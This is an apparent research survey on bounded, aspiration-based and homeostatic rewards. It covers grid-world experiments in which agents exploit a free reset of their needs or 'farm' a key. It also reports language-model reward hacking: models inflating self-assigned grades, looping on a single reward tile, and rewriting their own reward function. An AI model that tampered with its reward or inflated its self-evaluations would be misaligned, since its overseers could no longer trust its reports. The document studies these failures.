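This ceiling depends on the utility being bounded. Suppose an agent needs an hour to gather each berry and stops when another hour would add less than 0.001 to its utility. With the utility ln(1 + x), it stops at 999 berries. If it invents a machine that halves the work, it gathers 1,999. With 1 − e^(−x), it would stop at about 6.9 units, and the machine would raise that to only 7.6. As an agent becomes more capable, it needs less work for each unit, so a logarithmic utility restrains it less and less.

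The charge must also cover all the work the agent sets in motion, whether people or machines do it, along with computing, materials and land. If it counts only the agent's own hours, the agent can spend half an hour ordering the fortress from a builder, for a charge of 0.0005, which is less than the 0.0009 the fortress adds. The agent could also write a program to do the work, or build a helper that has no such limit, a danger that critics also raise about satisficers.

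The penalty has to cover harm to others as well as effort, since the easiest method may be harmful. If making ten paperclips takes 20 hours and stealing them takes one, a penalty for effort alone favours theft by 0.019. Making the penalty very high doesn't solve this either. At 0.06 per hour, the penalty for 20 hours of honest work would be 1.2, and the agent would never start. The penalty is also subject to Goodhart's law, because an agent can gain by finding effort or harm that it leaves out.

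### Aspirations in place of utilities

Jobst Heitzig's group at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research does not have the agent maximize any measure of success. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more quantities. One example is to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most a euro each. A thousand berries would be acceptable to a satisficer that wants at least ten, but not to an agent that aspires to ten.

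For a single quantity and an exact aspiration, such an agent can work as follows:

1. For each situation and each action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach.
2. It gives each action the value in that action's range that is closest to its current aspiration.
3. It picks one action whose value is at or below the aspiration and one whose value is at or above it. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration.
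4. When it sees the result, it sets a new aspiration at the same relative position in the new situation's range, and repeats the process.

Suppose an agent aspires to 8 berries. The hedge can yield 0 to 6 and the orchard 10 to 50, so the agent could toss a coin between taking 6 from the hedge and 10 from the orchard. Or it could go to a field with an expected range of 2 to 32, where 8 is a fifth of the way up. The field is equally likely to be rich, with a range of 4 to 44, or poor, with a range of 0 to 20. A fifth of the way up is 12 in a rich field and 4 in a poor one, which average 8.

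Dima and colleagues prove that their method meets any achievable aspiration, provided the agent's model of the world is correct and no situation can occur twice. When there are several quantities, the ranges become regions with many corners, so the method approximates them with simpler shapes, such as triangles for two quantities, to keep the calculation manageable.

The proof covers only averages. An agent that picked all 50 berries in the orchard 16% of the time, and none otherwise, would also average 8. But many plans can fulfil the same aspiration, and the group wants to use this freedom to choose the safer ones.

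Finding a good rule for choosing them is difficult. The group considered an agent that needed 14 apples within a week and could pick at most six a day. A rule meant to keep its aspirations away from the extremes made it pick six on each of the first two days, while one meant to keep its daily harvest away from the extremes made it wait four days, then pick two, six and six.

Aspirations remove the incentive behind Bostrom's example. An agent that aspires to a 99% chance of having ten paperclips gains nothing by raising that chance to 99.9%. But if ordinary care already gives 99.9%, the agent would sometimes have to fail on purpose to bring the chance down to 99%. Aspiring to a range of 99% to 100% avoids this. The agent then doesn't need to build a fortress, though only a further safety rule would stop it from choosing to.

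### Saturating rewards for language models

Companies train language models using rewards with diminishing returns, mainly to reduce reward hacking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers as those people would. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The scores have no upper limit, and very high ones are often wrong.

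Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the score r with

ln σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_ref is the score of an answer that is good enough, and σ(r − r_ref) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to that one. The transformed reward approaches zero from below as the answer improves.

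The effect is large when two answers are both good. Suppose people would prefer one to the reference 99% of the time and the other 99.9% of the time. With the drift penalty at a standard strength, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about ten, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01.

In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed reward gave better answers than the raw one at every amount of drift the researchers tested. The model also used fewer shortcuts that the reward model overrated, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. For helpfulness, the researchers set the reference at about the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers to each prompt. The transformation did worse than raw scores when every prompt had the same reference.

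*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref), which stays between 0 and 1. The table shows how much each reward increases when the score improves by 3.

| Improvement in r − r_ref | Raw score | ln σ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −6 to −3 | 3 | 2.95 | 0.045 |
| From −3 to 0 | 3 | 2.36 | 0.45 |
| From 0 to 3 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
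| From 3 to 6 | 3 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

Both σ and ln σ flatten for good answers, but only ln σ still strongly rewards improving a terrible answer. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with each kind of reward and had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model. The comparison corrected for length, and a 50% win rate means no change. After one pass through the data, the model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of the time, even though its scores had kept rising. The model trained with ln σ won 47.6% of the time, and the one trained with σ won 70.8%.

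Clipping the reward model's scores to a band around their average gave a win rate of zero. The band apparently moved with the scores, so it rose as the model learned to exploit the reward model. A fixed ceiling on the score did reduce reward hacking.

The saturating reward hardly improved the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit was that quality stayed high for longer, so exactly when the researchers stopped training mattered less. With Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model, training on raw scores caused no collapse, and the saturating reward made little difference.

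In such a reward, a heavier penalty for low scores may be more useful than diminishing returns. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) took the logarithm of harmlessness scores above a threshold and doubled the penalty below it. In 75% of comparisons that weren't ties, an AI judge found the resulting model more harmless than one trained on a plain sum of scores. It found the two about equally helpful. Removing the logarithm changed these results only slightly, but removing the extra penalty made the model much less helpful because it often avoided answering.

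Saturation can also be used to make a model more capable. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) presents a method that measures how saturated each of several rewards is and adjusts their weights during training, and applies it to mathematical reasoning and writing code. Like the logarithms in the example with two goals, the method redistributes effort without limiting the total.

### A limit on the signal or on the model

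A saturating reward limits how strongly training pushes a model towards higher scores, but the trained model may still have no point at which it has enough. Under both σ and ln σ, a higher score is always at least slightly better, so a model that always tried for the highest score would be consistent with the training.

Part of the measured benefit may come from a more stable critic rather than from moderation. A critic is a network, used in many training methods, that learns to predict the return, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect with GRPO, a method without a critic, and they take this as evidence that a stable critic is an important source of the benefit.

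GRPO may also undo the saturation, because it usually subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt and then divides by their spread. If a group has just two answers, with scores 3 and 6 above the reference, σ turns the scores into 0.953 and 0.998. After the subtraction and division they become −1 and 1, the same values the raw scores would give.

An agent rewarded for reaching a target may not learn to want only that amount. Suppose an agent is trained with a target of ten berries in fields that never hold more than ten. An agent that wants ten berries and one that wants as many as possible would behave identically there and earn the same reward. They would behave differently only in a field with more than ten. Maier and colleagues describe the general problem that far more models fit a finite set of training examples than would behave as intended in every situation.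 Their example is an image classifier that learns to associate insects with foliage and then fails to recognise insects on unusual backgrounds.

Training in fields with a surplus would distinguish the two berry agents. But the agent might still learn a rule that applies only to berries, rather than a general one about having enough, and gather nuts without limit. Language models have already been trained on many descriptions of moderation, which might help them generalize, but some have drifted into maximizing in tests where the task was to keep a quantity near a target.

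The planner that Dima and colleagues describe has the aspiration built into the procedure that chooses each action, so training does not have to instil it. But the planner needs an accurate model of its world and has to work through every situation that could arise. Nobody can yet write such a model for the situations in which people use language models.

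## An agent that can reset its own needs

An agent with a homeostatic reward can never gain more relief than its initial deficit. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University tested whether this limit leaves the agent little reason to cheat. The simulated agents had a task, three needs that grew over time, and an action that set all three needs to zero. Almost none of them learned the task.

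### The task, the needs and the reset

Most of the experiments used DoorKey, an 8-by-8 grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In a second task, KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of squares. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up, drop it, operate a door, or choose "done", which normally does nothing. The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a 17-step solution to DoorKey earns about 0.98.

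| Need | What relieves it | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | A view the agent has not yet had in this episode | 0.1 |
| Grasp | Picking up an object (in KeyCorridor, only the key) | 1 |
| Open | Opening or closing a door (in KeyCorridor, only opening the locked one) | 1 |

Each need starts at 0.5, stays between 0 and 1, and grows by a fixed amount at every step. At a growth rate of 1/160, a need takes 160 steps to rise from 0 to 1, and at 1/40 it takes 40. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, which is 0.75 at the start. When the drive falls, the agent receives the amount of the fall as a reward, in addition to the task reward. For example, the first time the agent picks up the key, the grasp need falls from about 0.5 to 0, which adds about 0.25 to the reward.

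In some runs, Metoyer changed "done" so that it emptied all three needs. Pressing it on the first step then earned the full 0.75.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. A small neural network predicts the return and gives each of the seven actions a probability, and the agent picks its actions at random according to those probabilities. After every 2,048 steps of experience, PPO makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, while limiting the size of each change. In most runs, it also rescaled the differences between actual and predicted returns to a standard spread within each small batch, which is called advantage normalization. A run lasted two million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

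| Task and growth rate | Normalization | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents therefore solved 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it.

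### A failure of learning

An agent that fails the task can earn at most 0.75, however often it presses the reset, because it gets no task reward and its relief cannot exceed 0.75. To find out what success would earn, Metoyer computed the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per task and replayed it with the needs running. An agent that solved the task after pressing the reset at the start, and sometimes again just before the goal, would have earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The shortest path would have earned at least 1.18 without any presses.

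The reset is worth using once or twice, but it adds very little. On a simplified grid, where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, the reset raised the best possible return by 0.012 at the slower growth rate and by 0.048 at the faster one. The best policy still reached the goal.

This differs from the classic account of wireheading, an older name for reward tampering. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the idea to a 1954 experiment in which rats pushed a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their brains. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an artificial agent raise the reward it observes, and showed that a reward-maximizing agent will choose to use it. Tampering is the best policy for that agent, whereas in Metoyer's grids the best policy solves the task, and PPO did not find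 it.

Metoyer compared the layouts only after the experiments were over, and the calculations assume an agent that can see the whole grid. The agents in the experiments saw only part of it, but their restricted view can't explain the failure on its own, because agents with the same view learned the task when "done" did nothing.

### What the agents did instead

The agents with the reset behaved almost at random. At the end of training in DoorKey, their choices were about as unpredictable as an even choice among 6.3 to 6.9 of the seven actions, compared with 1.1 to 3.1 for the matching agents without the reset. Agents with the reset picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and their episodes usually ran close to the 640-step limit.

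The trained agents kept their needs low. When Metoyer replayed them, the drive averaged between 0.02 and 0.04, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum possible relief. They had also learned to press the reset more often when needs grew faster, pressing on 6–10% of steps at the slower growth rate and 19–27% at the faster one. A random agent would press it on 14% of steps.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. A random agent presses about once every seven steps, and at the slower rate each need grows back to only about 0.04 in that time. The agent therefore collects nearly all the available relief before it has learned anything, so it can learn little from the needs except when to press. The reward for reaching the goal is rare at this stage, and the frequent small rewards from pressing may obscure it.

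The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Metoyer had predicted that many would partly learn the task and then lose that learning because of the reset. Of the 77 that reached the goal but did not keep succeeding, only seven showed that pattern. The other 70 had apparently reached the goal by luck and learned nothing from it.

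### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press in DoorKey, at the slower growth rate and with normalization on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

On the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer expected agents to keep pressing well above that point, and predicted that only three of 20 would solve the task at a penalty of 0.1. All 20 solved it, although they learned more slowly than agents without the reset. At a penalty of 0.01, most agents still pressed about 27 times per episode, for a total penalty of about 0.27. No run tested a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, so the runs don't show how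 sharply behavior changes between those values.

A penalty of this kind works only if the designer knows which action to penalize, and a designer who knows that could often remove the action altogether. A penalty makes more sense when the action also has a legitimate use, such as recalibrating a faulty sensor.

Agents with the needs and the reset did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. With normalization on, the task-reward agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the three needs raised this to 20, but adding both the needs and the reset lowered it to one. In KeyCorridor, the task-reward agents succeeded in all 20 runs, and those with the needs and the reset succeeded in none. With normalization off, the task-reward agents never solved DoorKey, so the comparison is uninformative in that case.

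### How much the fading needs helped

The success of agents without the reset does not show that satiation helped them, because their needs also rewarded them for picking up the key and opening the door. Agents whose needs never grew back first solved DoorKey after a median of about 283,000 steps, while agents with a growth rate of 1/160 took about 312,000. Agents with a much slower rate, 1/640, were the quickest at about 222,000. These differences didn't fit Metoyer's prediction that needs that grow back would create urgency and speed up learning, and Metoyer concluded that the benefit came from the first reward for each subgoal.

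Another test removed those rewards by keeping only the need to explore. Metoyer compared it with an episodic novelty bonus, scaling the two so that a random agent would get the same reward from either. With the novelty bonus, the agent solved DoorKey in 17 of 20 runs. With the need to explore, it solved 11 when the need grew at 1/640 and none at 1/160. On a larger 16 by 16 grid, the counts were 8, 6 and 0, and the difference between 8 and 6 could easily be due to chance. These results favor the novelty bonus for getting an agent to explore.

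### Farming the key

In the runs without the reset, some agents exploited their needs in another way, by repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it, which Metoyer calls farming. When the needs grew by 1/20 per step, farming agents averaged 137 to 184 attempts to pick something up per 640-step episode, although some of those attempts may have failed. A farming agent does pick up the key, which is an event the reward counts, whereas pressing the reset lowers an agent's needs without any such event.

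*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. Rewriting the formula for the drive would tamper with the function. The reset tampers with the input, because it leaves the formula alone and changes the needs that go into it.

Farming became more common as the needs grew faster. These are the counts for DoorKey with normalization on:

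| Growth per step | Agents that farmed |
|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10 |

At a regrowth rate of 1/160, the grasp need has grown back to about 0.06 ten steps after a pick-up, and relieving it earns about 0.004. At 1/20, it has grown back to 0.5, and relieving it earns 0.25. The cycle still brings no net gain, because the agent loses the same amount as the need grows back. The other two needs also rise almost to their maximum while the agent is busy with the key. At 1/20, farmers had an average discounted return of −0.94, while the best solutions Metoyer found earned at least 0.97 on every layout. On 199 of 200 layouts, the best solution included dropping the key and picking it up again once, so a single repeat doesn't prove that something has gone wrong.

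Before the relevant runs, Metoyer wrote down 94 predictions covering 23 hypotheses about the needs, the reset and farming. Nine of the hypotheses failed, five of them about farming. One of these five was a formula for predicting farming from the growth rate, the discount factor and the weight on the needs. It implied that lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 would leave at most two farmers out of ten, but seven farmed, as many as before. Another was that agents get stuck farming because they have not yet found the goal. When, early in training, Metoyer started agents in the room with the goal, 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

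Farming also did not carry over to KeyCorridor. Agents there made repeated pick-ups for a time, averaging up to about 28 per episode at the fastest growth rate, but then stopped, and all of them solved the task. In DoorKey, farming disappeared when Metoyer turned normalization off. That is a poor remedy, because agents trained on the task reward alone then learned nothing, and the reset still caused failure. Nobody yet has a good explanation of when an agent will farm a need.

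### A reward found by automated search

A designer might hope that an automated search would find a sturdier set of needs than a person can. In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for the best weight, amount of relief and rate of growth for each of four needs, twelve numbers in all. The agent could relieve these needs by seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, or opening and closing doors and boxes. The search and its checks took 1,560 training runs.

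The selected reward function rewards the first pick-up, the first drop and the first use of a door or box in each episode, and only the need for new views grows back. Agents with this reward solved DoorKey in all 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 for agents with the task reward alone. On a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had not used, they solved 4 of 20 runs, while agents with the task reward alone or the novelty bonus solved none. Agents with the original hand-made needs solved all 20, but those needs had the advantage of counting only the right key and the right door.

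Metoyer then added the free reset. Agents solved DoorKey in 4 of 20 runs, down from 20 of 20. Their success rate averaged over all of training fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents achieved with the task reward alone. The prediction of a collapse was on public record before this test, but readers have only Metoyer's word for the dates of the earlier predictions.

The search could not favour rewards that withstand a reset, because the worlds where it compared them had no reset. Evolution was limited in a similar way, since it shaped animals' drives in surroundings without refined drugs. Metoyer recommends that the worlds used in the search include every exploit the designer can foresee.

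### Addictive policies and self-awarded grades

Some researchers have looked for addiction in learning agents directly. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the video game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. An ordinary seed earned 20 points and lengthened the snake by one square. A "drug" earned k times as much and lengthened it by u squares, so it paid well at once but made the rest of the game harder. The researchers define addictive behaviour as compulsively pursuing short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total, and derive a condition on k that is enough to produce it:

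(k − 1) / γ > n² − L₀

Here n is the width of the grid and L₀ is the snake's starting length. They set n to 8, L₀ to 4 and γ to 0.9, so k would have to exceed 55. They ran one experiment with k at 1.5 and another with k at 6. They describe the second as meeting the condition, but by this formula both values are too small.

Agents in both experiments scored lower than agents on which the drug had no effect. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant, and an agent that ate whatever was nearest might produce similar results. The results are therefore better evidence that a tempting reward can disrupt learning than that agents become addicted. Behzadan and colleagues started from a theory of human addiction in which a drug always feels better than expected, so its learned value keeps rising. Their agents had neither this mechanism nor a need that the drug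 could satisfy.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested four language models on a text game with a similar temptation, in which drinking whisky earns a small reward but then makes most of the agent's moves random. All four scored close to the maximum without any training on the game.

Language models do worse when they control their own reward signal. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. A model trained on an outside score reached an accuracy of about 0.20. When models graded themselves but the grade did not affect the reward, they still overrated their summaries, though by less.

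Here tampering is the best policy, as in the delusion box, because the agent can always give itself a top grade and get the maximum reward, while honest work earns less. But an agent that tampers may still do the task: one model got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting argue that better-specified rewards can deal with ordinary reward hacking, but that preventing tampering requires a system in which the agent cannot influence the measurement. For a need-based agent, that would mean making sure it cannot alter the gauge that measures each need.

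A signal can also come from the agent less obviously, as when a language model is trained on rewards such as its own confidence in an answer, or the agreement among several of its answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that performance rose at first and later fell with every such method they tried, so a designer who stopped testing during the rise would miss the problem. This training strengthens whatever answers the model already favours, which helps only while those answers are mostly right.

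### From small grids to larger systems

The experiment gives a counterexample, in two tasks, to the claim that bounding a reward makes it safe from exploitation. Small grids also let a researcher separate what a reward favours from what an agent learns. Metoyer could compute a good solution to each layout and train 20 agents under most conditions, all on one Apple computer. Nobody can compute the best policy for a language model at work, so an observer who saw one tampering with its reward could not easily tell whether tampering earned the most reward or training had failed to find something better.

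The grid experiments are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. Metoyer used one learning algorithm and never varied the setting that encourages random behaviour, even though the failed agents acted almost randomly. The reset was also one of only seven actions, so an untrained agent used it often. A system with thousands of possible actions would seldom find a reset by accident, and one that could already do its task would receive the task reward often enough to learn from it. However, a capable system might look for the reset deliberately.

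Training can also trap language models in an exploit that scores lower than doing the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* describes a text version of a boat race in which each arrow on the track gives points. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow, much as Metoyer's farmers handled the key. They scored about 22 points, while completing laps could have earned about 50. The researchers say the models never tried a whole lap because they could read the grid and head straight for the nearest reward.

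Language models have tampered with their reward less often in experiments where they had to discover the tactic themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews work by Carson Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In a setting they had not seen before, some models then rewrote their own reward function, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. According to the review, such a series may not arise naturally in training, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour.

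## Switching between needs too often, or not at all

An agent with several needs has to decide which one to serve, even if it never tampers with any of them. One rule is to serve whichever need is greatest at the moment. *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof that this rule is optimal when switching between activities carries no penalty. If the agent has to walk from one activity to the other, it can die from following this rule even when food and water are plentiful.

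### Leaving too soon

Suppose berries and a pond lie 10 steps apart. Hunger and thirst each grow by 0.01 at every step. A bite or a sip takes one step and relieves its need by 0.05. An agent that takes n bites, walks to the pond, takes n sips and walks back has used 20 + 2n steps. Neither need ends higher than it began if

0.05n ≥ 0.01 × (20 + 2n)

This simplifies to 0.03n ≥ 0.2, so the agent must take at least seven bites and seven sips on each round.

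| Bites and sips per visit | Steps per round | Growth of each need | Relief of each need | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.22 | 0.05 | +0.17 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.10 | +0.14 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| 7 | 34 | 0.34 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

The rule sends the agent away much earlier. Suppose it reaches the berries with a hunger of 0.50 and a thirst of 0.47. After one bite, its hunger is 0.46 and its thirst is 0.48, so it leaves for the pond. It arrives with a hunger of 0.56 and a thirst of 0.58, and after one sip hunger is again the greater need. By the time it gets back to the berries, its hunger has risen to 0.67. If a need of 1 is fatal, the agent dies on its third round trip.

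Both needs grow at the same rate, so walking never changes which is greater, but each bite or sip shifts the gap between them by 0.05. The agent might take two bites if it stays where it is when the needs are equal, or if the gap starts wider, but two is still too few. Biologists call this frequent switching dithering.

An agent that planned the whole trip would stay longer, because it would count the walk as a drawback of leaving. Dithering is therefore a fault of short-sighted agents, whose behaviour is also the easiest for people to interpret.

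### How animals stay with an activity

The simplest fix is hysteresis, in which the agent leaves its current activity only when another need exceeds the current one by a set margin. In the example, a margin of 0.15 is just enough. The agent arrives at the berries with its hunger slightly more than 0.15 above its thirst, and leaves when its thirst is more than 0.15 above its hunger. The difference between the two has to change by slightly more than 0.30. Each bite changes it by 0.05, so this takes seven bites.

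Animals may get the same result without storing a margin anywhere. In 1985 the biologists Alasdair Houston and Brian Sumida proposed that performing an activity strengthens the motivation for it, a form of positive feedback. Marshall and colleagues express this in a model in which each activity has a motivation that is separate from the need behind it, and the animal does whatever it is most motivated to do. With the settings they use as an illustration, the motivation to eat changes at the rate

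relief + (hunger − motivation to eat) − c × motivation to drink

where relief is the speed at which eating reduces hunger, and is zero when the animal is doing something else. Houston and Sumida's model corresponds to c = 0. If eating reduces hunger by 0.2 per unit of time, the motivation to eat settles at 0.4 above the hunger itself. The motivation to drink, which gets no such boost, drifts towards the level of the thirst. Thirst must then exceed hunger by about 0.4 before the animal leaves, so the feedback has created a margin.

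When c is above zero, each motivation also suppresses the other (cross-inhibition). If the suppression is strong enough, one motivation's small lead over the other grows into a large one, and the animal stays longer with its current activity. Marshall and colleagues simulated an animal moving between food and water, interrupted it at random times, and scored it by the sum of its squared needs. They varied the travel time and the rate of interruption, each over a tenfold range. The best settings included cross-inhibition in every case, because it reduced switching.

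The gain was modest, since the best and worst settings differed by a little over 12% on average. The simulation also did not model how needs grow over time, so we can learn little from it about how long an animal can safely ignore one.

Real animals do persist with one choice before switching. Studies cited by Marshall and colleagues found that several species make longer visits and switch less often when their food sources are further apart. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* describes mice that were both hungry and thirsty and could repeatedly choose food or water. The mice made long runs of the same choice, with sudden switches between runs. They didn't fill up on one before turning to the other, or alternate regularly once the two needs were equal. Each choice depended mainly on the one just before it.

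An animal can persist at one activity and still monitor its surroundings. In *Top-down regulation of ingestive behavior fragmentation*, mice eating pasta sometimes stopped for a few seconds to look around or move, then went back to eating. An artificial agent could likewise pause to check for danger, or for a message from its owner, without giving up its task.

An agent that persists too long with one need becomes single-minded, which fading drives were supposed to prevent. Suppose the agent at the berries has no hunger left and its thirst is growing. With a margin of 0.15, it reaches the pond with a thirst of about 0.26, and with a margin of 0.5, about 0.61. With a margin of 0.9, it leaves so late that it dies one step short of the water. If the margin is larger than any need can become, the agent never leaves the berries.

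The right margin also depends on the surroundings. If the berries and the pond were 20 steps apart, the agent would need 14 bites per visit and a margin of about 0.33. Marshall and colleagues found that the best settings changed unpredictably with travel times and interruptions, but that a broad range of settings with strong cross-inhibition performed within 3% of the best. A designer may therefore not have to tune them precisely.

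Another way to prevent endless persistence is to make it weaken over time. *A model of naturalistic decision making in preference tests* treats each behavior as a pattern of brain activity that sustains itself until adaptation, a gradual weakening through use, makes it unstable. The animal then switches even if the food has not run low, which would explain why laboratory animals move between foods that never run out. In such a design, positive feedback keeps the agent on its task at first, and something like habituation later lets it switch. The designer still has to choose how long that takes.

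### One learner or several

In these models, each need has a separate motivation until the agent makes a choice. A reinforcement learning agent usually combines its needs earlier, into a single reward that it learns from. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares the two arrangements.

Their agents lived in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Each agent had an internal level for each resource. The levels started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. The agent saw only its own levels and the squares around it, and it had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

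The first type of agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action. Its reward was the fall in a drive that combined all four needs. The second type had four smaller networks, each rewarded only for relieving one need. Each network gave every action a value, and the agent took the action with the highest total across the four networks. Both types had about 1.09 million parameters.

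The modular agents reached stable levels sooner, while the single networks at first overshot their set points. The modular agents also needed almost no deliberate exploration. A single network did better if it began with thousands of steps of largely random movement, but the modular agents did as well or better when they acted at random only 1% of the time from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one network moves the agent toward its own resource, the other networks learn about places they would not have chosen.

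In a final test, the researchers waited until halfway through the agent's life and then fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The single networks became much worse at managing the other three needs and did not clearly recover, while the modular agents were barely affected.

The formula for the combined drive may account for much of this difference. The drive was the square root of the sum of the needs' fourth powers, so one very large need, such as the thirst that nothing could quench, left little reward for meeting the others. With one level stuck 15 away from its set point, reducing another need from 1 to 0 lowers the combined drive by only about 0.002. A different formula might therefore have prevented the problem without dividing the agent into modules.

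The comparison also gives little evidence about dithering, because Dulberg and colleagues measured how far levels were from their set points, not how often agents switched. They set the discount factor at 0.5, the value that worked best for the single network, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Agents that look further ahead might behave differently.

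An agent that adds up its modules' votes can get stuck when two modules vote equally strongly for opposite directions. Marshall and colleagues had to start their simulated animal with slightly unequal needs, because equal ones would have left it stuck between food and water. Dulberg and colleagues propose a more elaborate arbitrator, such as another learning agent that adjusts the weight of each need. The designer would have to make sure that the arbitrator's own reward did not favour a single need without limit.

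### Trading against a changing appetite

An agent that switches between needs also changes its mind about what things are worth, and a trader can profit from that. For example, an agent that is full might sell its ten berries for one coin each, because they are worth nothing to it at the moment. By evening it is hungry and buys them back for ten coins each. It now has the same ten berries and 90 fewer coins, and the trader can repeat the trade the next day.

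Millidge, who proposed wrapping rewards in a feedback loop, acknowledged that a trader can exploit homeostatic preferences by buying goods from an agent when it doesn't value them and selling them back when it does. He compared this to ordinary trading strategies and argued that the loss is not very serious, because the trader has to wait for the need to grow back. By contrast, an agent that would always pay to swap an apple for a pear, a pear for a plum and a plum for an apple could lose its money as fast as it could trade.

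The delay limits a bird's losses more than a software agent's, because the agent's needs can grow back much faster. In the example, an animal that gets hungry once a day loses 90 coins a day. In some of Metoyer's experiments, needs grow back in 160 steps. At one step per second, an agent with such needs could go round the loop 540 times a day and lose 48,600 coins. A trader who can make the need grow faster, for instance by interfering with the agent's supplies, has an even shorter wait. The designer can slow the loss by making needs grow slowly or by limiting how often the agent trades.

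Foresight can remove the problem. If the agent expects its berries to be worth ten coins to it by evening, and discounts by 10% over the day, it will not sell them in the morning for less than nine. Selling at nine and buying back at ten is not a mistake by its own standards, because it prefers to have the money earlier. Such an agent has one consistent set of preferences over whole histories or, equivalently, a reward that is a fixed function of the world and its internal state.

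Foresight works only if the agent predicts its needs and the later price correctly and discounts at a constant rate. An agent that discounts a day's delay steeply only when the delay is about to start may plan to keep its berries and then sell them anyway. An agent that wrongly expects to stay full can still lose money on every round. A designer who uses foresight to protect an agent from traders also needs another way to limit hoarding.

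### Work left half done

Most jobs that people would give an AI agent involve no walking, but they take time to resume, which creates the same problem as the berries and the pond. Suppose a repair needs 60 minutes of work, and the agent spends 10 minutes finding its place each time it starts or returns. Done in one go, the repair takes 70 minutes. If the agent switches to another job every 15 minutes, only 5 minutes of each turn are useful, and the repair takes 12 turns, or 180 minutes of the agent's time. With 10-minute turns, the agent never finishes the repair, though it can look busy throughout.

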